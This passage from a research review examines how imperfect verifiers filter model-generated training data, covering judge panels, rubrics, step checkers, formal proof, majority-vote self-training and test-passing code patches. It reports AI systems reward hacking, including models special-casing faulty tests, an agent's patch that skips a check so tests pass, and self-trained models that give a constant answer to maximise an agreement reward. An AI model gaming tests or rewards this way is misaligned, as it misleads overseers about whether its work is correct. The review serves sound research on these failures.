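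|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Some of these hacks are sound mathematics. In one example, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model estimated their size, searched nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. The solution bypasses the intended number theory, but it wouldn't teach a model anything false.

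Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts identified. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. With those error rates, it would overstate any true rate below about 30%, and a measured 21% would correspond to a true rate of about 9%. The false-alarm rate may be lower in practice, since the experts' sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions and the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. The rates in the table could therefore be too high or too low.

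### Does training on flawed solutions do harm?

The most direct comparison is in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), which trained smaller models on a larger model's solutions to questions about dates. Of the solutions with right answers, 28% had incorrect reasoning. The researchers picked out the sound ones by hand and trained models on both sets. Models trained on all the solutions with right answers did 5% to 11% better than those trained on the smaller, hand-picked set. When both sets were the same size, models trained on the hand-picked set did 5% to 8% better.

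Flawed solutions therefore helped less than sound ones, but adding them to the sound ones still helped. EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent, similarly improved even though most of its new memories were wrong.

Even solutions with wrong answers can be useful. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 solutions with training on only the 421 that were correct, and concludes that the wrong ones still teach a model how to break down and check a problem. Filtering by answer had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. Deng and colleagues joined wrong attempts to a correct solution, with a short prompt to reflect between them. With 15,000 examples, this raised one model's average across six benchmarks by 6.1 points over ordinary rejection sampling, and with 100,000 by about 3 points. But their format marks the wrong attempts as failures, and nothing marks the errors in a flawed solution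 that reaches the right answer.

Other experiments favor stricter filters. In *NaturalReasoning* (2025), a model learned more from science solutions that matched reference answers than from the larger, unfiltered set. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) goes further by having a program recompute every step. In its example, the program rejects a solution that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the right answer, 45, which would pass a check of the final answer alone. The paper credits this filter with accuracy that keeps rising over successive rounds of training.

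These studies mostly measure harm by whether final answers are correct, which is also how rejection sampling selects its examples. A model that has learned to guess well can score highly on such a test. A finding of little harm is therefore reassuring if only the answers matter, but it is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

### Scoring the whole solution

Mang and colleagues measured both answers and reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem that listed what a sound solution must establish. A rubric might require the solver to rule out division by zero, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. They then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and used that score as the reward instead of a 1 or 0 for whether the final answer was correct.

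They tested both versions on AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under the usual measure, a problem counted as solved if one attempt reached the right answer, while the verified measure also required Gemini to find the reasoning sound.

| Reward during training | At least one right answer | At least one right answer with sound reasoning |
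|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

When the reward depended only on the final answer, more than half of the apparent successes had unsound solutions. Rubric training raised the usual measure by 26 points and the verified measure by 36, so checking only the answers would have missed part of the improvement. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute that rise to longer, more detailed solutions.

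Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could have favored the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no such bias, but they couldn't separate the value of the rubrics from the value of learning from a stronger model. Keeping only solutions that scored 10 would also let some errors through, since 17.6% of them had flawed reasoning.

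### Checking each step

A step-level checker evaluates every step, so it can reject a solution even when the final answer is right. One common type is the process reward model, which is trained on examples of good and bad steps. Labeling these examples by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers label steps automatically by having a model continue the solution several times from each step. Hwang and colleagues used four continuations and marked a step as the first mistake if none reached the right answer.

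Labels made this way have the same weakness as checking the final answer against a key. In the problem with the two functions, the model wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. Nearly every continuation from that step would probably end with the right answer, because the step already states it, so the method would label the step as good.

Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason such checkers did badly on ProcessBench. They scored each checker by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on fully correct ones, which gives a low score to a checker that accepts or rejects everything.

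| Checker | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (automatic labels) | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (human labels) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o (prompted to review) | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini (prompted to review) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All four did worse on harder problems, where flawed solutions with right answers are most common. Models that reason at length before giving a verdict have since become much stronger, but training on automatic labels still works poorly. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained this way again scored very low.

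A checker can find the faulty step in a solution without correctly identifying what is wrong with it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that correctly singled out a step in a geometric series but misidentified the error, and its correction led to a wrong result. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the checker could also repair the solution.

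Giving a checker the correct answer may not help it find errors in solutions that reach that answer through faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's answer was wrong, having the correct one raised the share of errors the models found by 30 percentage points. When the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, the share fell from about 52% to 44%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

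At these rates, an average checker would add little to an answer key. The key alone would keep all 154 physics solutions with right answers, of which 84% are sound. If the checkers also reviewed these solutions without seeing the key, they would on average reject 12 or 13 of the 24 flawed ones and about 45 of the 130 sound ones. The share of kept solutions that are sound would rise only to about 88%. The best checker, Claude Fable 5, wrongly rejected just 4% of the sound solutions, so a developer with access to a strong model could do much better.

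Yeadon and colleagues found that checkers flagged far fewer errors when told that a solution's wrong answer was correct than when given no reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of such solutions without a reference answer and 19% with the wrong one. In 98 of 177 cases where a checker had identified the exact faulty step without a reference answer, it passed the solution when given the wrong one. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

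### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof removes the need to judge the steps. A person or a model writes the problem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program would catch a skipped case or a division by zero. Used as a filter, it would reject every proof with an invalid step, which answer keys and model judges can't guarantee.

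However, the program verifies only the statement it receives. Someone must first translate the problem from ordinary language, and the translated problem may be easier than the original or mean something else. Wang, Yang and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to using formal proof more widely.

The problem with the two functions again provides an example. It asks for all pairs that satisfy the equation, so a full solution has two parts:

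- The pair f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 satisfies the equation.
- No other pair does.

A careless translation might include only the first part. Lean would then accept a one-line proof, since both sides equal n + 1. If the system stored this as a solved olympiad problem, the training example would contain a valid proof but leave out nearly all of the problem's difficulty.

Smaller differences are harder to notice. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. When g(n+1) is larger than f(n+1), a literal translation of f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1 gives 1, while ordinary arithmetic gives zero or a negative number. The change is harmless in this problem because the other side of the equation is always at least 2, so it can't equal either result. In another problem, the same translation could make a false statement provable.

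*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) automatically translated human-written reasoning steps into a simpler formal logic than Lean's and examined 39 that failed a formal check. In 21 cases the person's reasoning was wrong, in 11 the translation was wrong, and in 7 the dataset's own formal annotations were wrong. Nearly half of the rejections therefore came from errors in the formal version, not in the reasoning. The count covers only rejected steps, so it doesn't show how often a bad translation lets a false step through.

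When a developer trains a model on ordinary written solutions, a formal proof can confirm that a result is true even though the written explanation beside it contains a miracle step, an unjustified jump to the correct answer. The proof's guarantee covers the explanation only if someone also checks that both make the same argument.

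## Answers kept because the model's own attempts agree

Many problems have neither a known answer nor a statement precise enough for a formal proof. A developer can still train on them by having the model attempt each problem several times and treating the most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model more likely to give it again.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

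Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A vote of five is right if at least three attempts are:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%

Now suppose the model has a systematic misconception, so that it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. The same sum becomes:

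10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 ≈ 16%

The wrong answer made up 70% of the attempts, but it becomes the label 84% of the time. More attempts widen the gap between the two cases:

| Attempts | Vote is right if each attempt is right 60% of the time | Vote is right if each attempt is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 68% | 16% |
| 25 | 85% | 2% |
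| 65 | 95% | under 0.1% |

The harm comes from wrong attempts agreeing with each other. If the 70% of attempts that are wrong were spread evenly over seven answers, the right answer would be three times as common as any of them and would usually be the one kept.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. First, the vote may miss the answer the model is more likely to give. If each of m attempts is right with probability ρ, the chance of this is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. Second, the more likely answer may itself be wrong, and neither more attempts nor a wide winning margin can reveal that.

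Requiring stronger agreement doesn't solve this. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that accepts a label only under strict consensus and also marks some answers as wrong. The table compares a simple majority of five attempts with a rule that all five must agree, using an invented set of 1,000 questions, 800 of the 60% kind and 200 on which the model has the misconception.

| Rule | Labels kept | Correct | Wrong, ordinary questions | Wrong, misconception |
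|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 1,000 | 579 | 254 | 167 |
| All five agree | 105 | 63 | 8 | 34 |

The stricter rule discards nearly 90% of the questions, but the share of kept labels that are correct rises only from 58% to 60%. The rule removes most of the accidental errors, so the misconception now accounts for 80% of the wrong labels, up from 40%.

### Voting on the test questions

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the questions of a benchmark without showing it the answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model attempt each question 64 times and took the most common final answer as the label. They then scored 32 of the attempts, giving 1 to those that matched the label and 0 to the rest, and trained the model to make the rewarded attempts more likely. When a question came up again, they computed a new label from the updated model's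 attempts.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On these benchmarks, the trained model's average attempt was better than the original model's majority vote, so the model did more than memorize its first set of labels.

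On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12, and in ten attempts the model answers 15 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each. The most common answer is 15, so it becomes the label. The six other numbers still get a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct even though the label is wrong.

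That explains how training can tolerate many wrong labels, but the count of correct rewards makes the method look better than it is. In this example, every positive reward goes to the wrong answer, and the one correct attempt gets no reward.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during TTRL with three models. They classed 44.5% of the problems as solvable throughout and 21.6% as degraded, meaning the model's accuracy on them fell. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Llama-3.2-3B's average on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although 53.8% of the problems degraded. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of MATH-500 reliably, only 0.8% degraded.

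The average can rise because the model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time. On the other problems, the right answer often gets some of the votes for a while and then disappears. With Llama on MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of attempts while the winning answer was still changing from step to step, and in 3.3% once the winning answer had settled.

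### When the model also writes the questions

R-Zero does without existing questions as well. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. One round goes as follows:

1. The Challenger writes practice questions, and the Solver, which doesn't change during this step, answers each one ten times. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, where p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch.
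2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new questions.
3. The Solver answers each of these ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps a question if three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains on the kept questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

The updated Solver then faces a newly trained Challenger. Before the penalty is applied, the Challenger gets 1 point for a question if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight do and nothing if all ten do. The idea is that a model learns most from problems at the edge of its ability, but a vote is also least decisive on those problems.

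Huang and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy against answers from stronger models, GPT-4o for one sample and Gemini for another. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, which scored 42.6% before training.

| Round | Correct labels, GPT-4o as key | Correct labels, Gemini as key | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4% |
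| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5% |

The two answer keys give different accuracy levels, and both can contain errors, but accuracy falls steadily under both, partly because the questions got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's.

Many questions from later R-Zero rounds had no correct answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Among the round-five questions that passed the agreement filter, 27.6% were valid, so the filter lowered the share of valid questions.

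The Challenger's reward helps explain this. Suppose the Challenger writes a question about the length of the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 30. No such rectangle exists, since the largest possible area is 25. Some of the Solver's attempts might leave out the area, others might contain an algebra mistake that produces a plausible number, and the vote would split. The Challenger would receive a high reward for that split, and the filter would keep the question with the most common answer.

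To test whether invalid questions do harm, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and separately on the same set with those 507 repaired. The final score was 46.5% with the invalid questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from round five. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups and barely penalized it.

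Label accuracy alone doesn't determine when performance falls. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while a 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 48.8% of its labels were correct. They suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases. Results were worse when one model served as both Challenger and Solver. Its label accuracy fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, and its score declined from the second round on.

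### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted 16 problems 32 times each, and the researchers rewarded the attempts that matched the majority answer. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition-style problems, its accuracy on three held-out tests at first rose about as fast as it did when they rewarded matches to the true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about double the original model's accuracy, and then collapsed.

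The reward for agreeing jumped at the same time. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few random words followed by a boxed 1. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, but the correct answer is 8. All 32 attempts gave the same answer, so they all earned the full reward for matching the majority. A validator based on agreement would accept all of these records.

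The reward depends on whether the model's attempts agree, not on whether they are correct. A model can therefore earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem, and on a large set of hard problems this is easier to learn than how to solve them.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a single problem. If the winning answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct. In the earlier example of a misconception, if each update doubled the odds of the winning answer, the probability of the right answer would fall from 30% to about 18%, 10% and then 5% over three updates.

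The theorem explains why a model becomes more certain of the answers it already tends to give, but it doesn't describe the final stage that Shafayat and colleagues saw, in which the model answers 1 to everything. The original model's most common answers differed from problem to problem, so the model must have stopped giving most of them by that stage, and the theorem's assumption that the winning answer stays the same no longer holds.

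He et al. tried five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, Qwen3-1.7B collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Stability depended heavily on the size of the training set. Over 600 steps, the model stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 or more, agreement rose while accuracy fell. With few problems, the model seems to settle on an answer to each and then has little left to learn, which would explain why TTRL works on small benchmarks.

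In one of their experiments, they trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them, and its scores on other competition problems still improved. Training can make the model give its most common answer more often, which can help on problems where that answer is right, even if the training labels are wrong. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the labels were correct.

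### Ways to delay or prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to hold back 1% of DAPO with true answers and stop training when accuracy on it peaked. The second was to take all the labels from the original model and never update them, which kept training stable and did about as well. The last was to train only on the one-third of problems with the strongest initial agreement. Accuracy then kept improving over three passes through the data and came close to the accuracy reached by training on the full set with true answers.

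Fixed labels stop the model from changing its own target, but they keep every systematic error the original model made. Choosing problems with strong agreement has the same weakness as requiring all five attempts to agree, so its success suggests that the answers the model gave consistently were mostly right on this set.

Several methods from 2026 try to keep the right answer among the model's attempts for longer. Lin and colleagues' TTRL-Guard tracks how often the most common answer to each problem changes. While that answer is still changing, the system reduces the reward for matching it and gives a small reward to other common answers. The system often skips a problem if the top answer once had close rivals but now leads by a wide margin. TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded problems with Llama-3.2-3B from 60.2% to 28.0%, and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%.

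A simpler option is to give a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large the bonus must be. They also prove that encouraging exploration equally for all answers leaves their ranking unchanged, so it can preserve a correct minority answer but can't make it the top answer. In their test on MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. The bonus is most useful if something else can later pick out the right answer.

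Li and colleagues built R-Quest to improve on R-Zero by checking the questions. They first train the Solver to recognize invalid questions, using examples labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol. In each round, the Solver rejects a question if it judges it invalid in most of nine attempts, and a frozen copy of the original model checks for repeated question types. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the original model, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. R-Quest still takes its answer labels from a vote, so a wrong answer to a valid question would pass if the attempts shared the same misconception.

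Other designs bring in evidence from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the Challenger human-written examples and mixes human problems into the training set. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the attempts, which can overturn a wrong answer that many attempts agree on.

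He et al. tested Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one. Qwen3-1.7B judged its own expressions by verifying a short calculation instead of choosing the most common answer, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

### The theory of imperfect filters

Training repeatedly on a model's own output can make later models worse, an effect called model collapse. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) analyze when selecting the data prevents this. For a simple setting, in which linear classifiers sort points into two groups, they conclude that even an imperfect validator can be good enough to prevent collapse.

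The filtering formula from the first section shows why. Take a question with two possible answers and a learner that has unlimited data and adopts whichever label is more common. Let e be the share of generated labels that are wrong, with r and b again the validator's rates of false rejection and false acceptance. The learner ends up with the right answer if

(1 − e)(1 − r) > e·b

For the learner to recover the right answer, retained precision, the share of kept labels that are correct, must be above 50%. Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong, and the validator rejects 5% of the correct ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. The kept labels then include 38% of the original set that are correct and 24% that are wrong, so the learner recovers the right answer even though most of the original labels were wrong.

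The condition has to hold for each kind of question separately. For questions where the validator shares the learner's misconception, e might be 70% and b 90%. The left side is then about 0.29 and the right side 0.63, so the condition fails and more data only reinforces the learner's mistake.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) looks at many rounds of filtering and retraining. At first the model improves because the validator removes erratic examples. In the long run, the model converges on the validator's "knowledge center", roughly the validator's own estimate of the truth. If that estimate is biased, the model moves away from the truth. The analysis assumes that quality can be measured by a single distance from a true model, which is a strong simplification for language.

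A model can improve and then get worse, as an invented example shows. The true value of a quantity is 10, the model's estimate is 7, and the validator's estimate is 12. Each round of filtering and retraining halves the gap between the two estimates, so the model's estimate rises to 9.5 after one round and 10.75 after two, then moves further from 10 as it approaches 12.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
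|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| Many | 12.0 | 2.0 |

The model ends up better than it started but worse than after one round. A developer without the true value couldn't tell when to stop, because the validator's approval keeps rising.

In this theory, the validator's belief stays fixed. The closest case in practice is Shafayat and colleagues' second remedy, in which the original model produces all the labels. When the labels come from the current model's votes, each update also changes the validator, so its original belief no longer limits how far the model can drift.

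## Code kept because the tests pass

When a model labels its own answers by voting, the labels can change as the model changes. Software tests are a more stable check. Most projects have a suite of these small programs, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A developer can run the tests on a coding agent's work and train a model on the attempts that pass.

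### From a bug report to a training example

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. Each task consists of a bug report or feature request, the project's code at the time, and the tests. An agent reads the request, searches the code and edits files. The system then runs the tests on the agent's change, known as a patch. If they pass, the whole run becomes a training example, including any steps that didn't contribute to the patch.

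Pan and colleagues kept 491 passing runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging about 19 turns each, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from other Python projects, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Further training on its own passing runs did not help, but a model in a different agent program with a more fixed workflow did improve by learning from its own runs.

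Agent KB stores the same kind of material in a memory bank, with some of its records drawn from SWE-Gym's raw tasks. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that tests also provide the reward in reinforcement learning for coding models such as Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5, and it lists noisy test suites as a limitation.

### What the tests leave out

SWE-bench, whose design SWE-Gym follows, grades a patch with two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes before the change and should still pass afterwards.

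Tests cover only some inputs, so a patch that passes them can fix the reported case but not a closely related one, or break a feature that no test uses. An agent can also fit its code to the test. If a test expects 20 for a certain input, the agent can write a function that returns 20 for that input and wrong answers for all others. *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models often adjust their code to match incorrect test feedback. Passing tests is also weak evidence that another programmer could understand and maintain the code.

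### A patch that passes and is wrong

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's Point2D function creates a point in the plane and should reject coordinates that contain the imaginary number i. A user reported that it also rejected the point (1, 2) when automatic simplification was off.

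The function raises an error if Python treats the imaginary part of any coordinate as true. With simplification on, the imaginary part of 1 is 0, which Python treats as false, so the point passes. With simplification off, SymPy leaves the imaginary part as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the function raises an error. The project's developers fixed this by checking explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory, a coding agent, instead skipped the check whenever simplification was off.

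| Coordinates | Simplification | Old code | Agent's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | On | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| (1, 2) | Off | Rejects (the reported bug) | Accepts | Accepts |
| (i, 1) | On | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| (i, 1) | Off | Rejects | Accepts (a new bug) | Rejects |

The benchmark's tests did not cover the last row, so the agent's patch counted as a solution.

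Suppose a system stores this run, and a model extracts the lesson "if a check rejects valid input in one mode, skip the check in that mode". A later agent finds that a shop's website rejects valid discount codes from customers who aren't logged in. It follows the lesson and turns off the check for those customers. A test with a valid code now passes, but the website also accepts expired codes.

### How often passing patches are wrong

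Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

They then built PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. It found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't settle the other 51. Of the 22, 11 broke something that had worked, and 6 fixed only part of the issue.

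From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, so a training set selected by the same tests would have a retained precision of about 89%. The estimate depends heavily on the unsettled patches, which experts found hard to judge. If all of those were wrong too, about 31% of passing patches would be wrong.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests, at about $1.60 per task. It found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. On these tasks, the new tests showed that 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%) were wrong. These shares are higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate partly because they cover only tasks with weak tests.

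One of the tasks was to make a charting function fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covered only data with values missing from both x and y. An agent's patch removed the blanks from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths, so it failed when only x had a gap. The patch could also go wrong without an error, as in this invented example:

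| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | missing |
| 3 | 3 | 30 |

Removing the blanks leaves 2 and 3 for x, and 10 and 30 for y. The lengths match, so the function would fit a curve through (2, 10) and (3, 30), although (2, 10) isn't in the data.

Some wrong patches passed because the grading program, which reads test results from a log, misread the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines. Yu and colleagues found labeling errors of this kind in more than half of the tasks. They used a repaired program and the additional tests to identify 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct.

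### What maintainers would accept

A patch can also behave correctly but be too badly written for a project to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the agents' results for this strictness.

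Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing patches. The agents' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other code or failing to fix the issue, and others for style or for ignoring a project's conventions, so a rejected patch wasn't necessarily wrong.

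METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for current agents. But a training set that keeps every passing run would include both kinds of rejected patch, and a model trained on it could learn the poor style along with the fixes.

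### When the tests reject good work

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

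Most of these problems cause the tests to reject correct patches. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

Filtering training runs with such a test discards sound ones and favors agents that happen to know the expected name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the issue didn't ask for but that later appeared in the software's release notes. All the models OpenAI probed could reproduce the official fix or details of the description for some tasks. A run that passes because the model already knew such details may contain a correct patch, but it teaches a model little about how to find one.

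### More cheating after training on honest solutions

Better tests and careful review would remove most of the bad patches described so far. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested whether training can still go wrong when every remaining solution is acceptable. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the check without doing the task properly.

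They made the training set in three steps:

1. They instructed the model to pass all the tests, even if it had to write special cases. It did so in 28% of its solutions.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones and removed any remaining hacks with a model judge. Azarbal then checked a large number by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
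3. They deleted the instruction to pass all the tests and trained GPT-4o-mini on the problems, reasoning and honest solutions.

On new problems of the same kind, the model wrote special cases significantly more often after training than before. When the researchers trained on the honest solutions but left the instruction in, the model wrote special cases less often than it had before training. Deleting the instruction had taught the model to respond to an ordinary request as if someone had urged it to pass every test.

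The reasoning in the honest solutions suggests how this happened. One task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote a correct function. A validator that checked only the code would find nothing wrong. Across the honest solutions, the model mentioned the test cases in 50% of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as incorrect in 20%.

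Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. If the effect depended only on hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini, the other models shouldn't have shown it. GPT-4o hacked more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training on examples with the instruction deleted than after training on examples that kept it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training had reinforced the habit of thinking about the tests, even though the model had not acted on those thoughts in the examples.

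### Objections and a follow-up

Some readers of the post questioned this explanation. One suggested that the filter had mostly kept problems that were hard to hack, where the model could talk about hacking but had little opportunity to do it. Azarbal replied that with ten samples per problem, they could often find an honest solution even where hacking was common.

Another objection was to the claim that training on honest solutions had produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacked ones. The hacked examples still included the instruction to pass all the tests, so the model trained on them could have learned to hack only when given that instruction. This weakens the comparison, but not the finding that hacking rose above its original level.

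The most useful missing test is to train a model on the same code with the reasoning removed or rewritten, which Azarbal agreed would be valuable. If hacking still rose without the reasoning, something else in the data would have to be the cause. The existing experiment also covers only one type of programming task, and its authors think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current leading models hack rewards.

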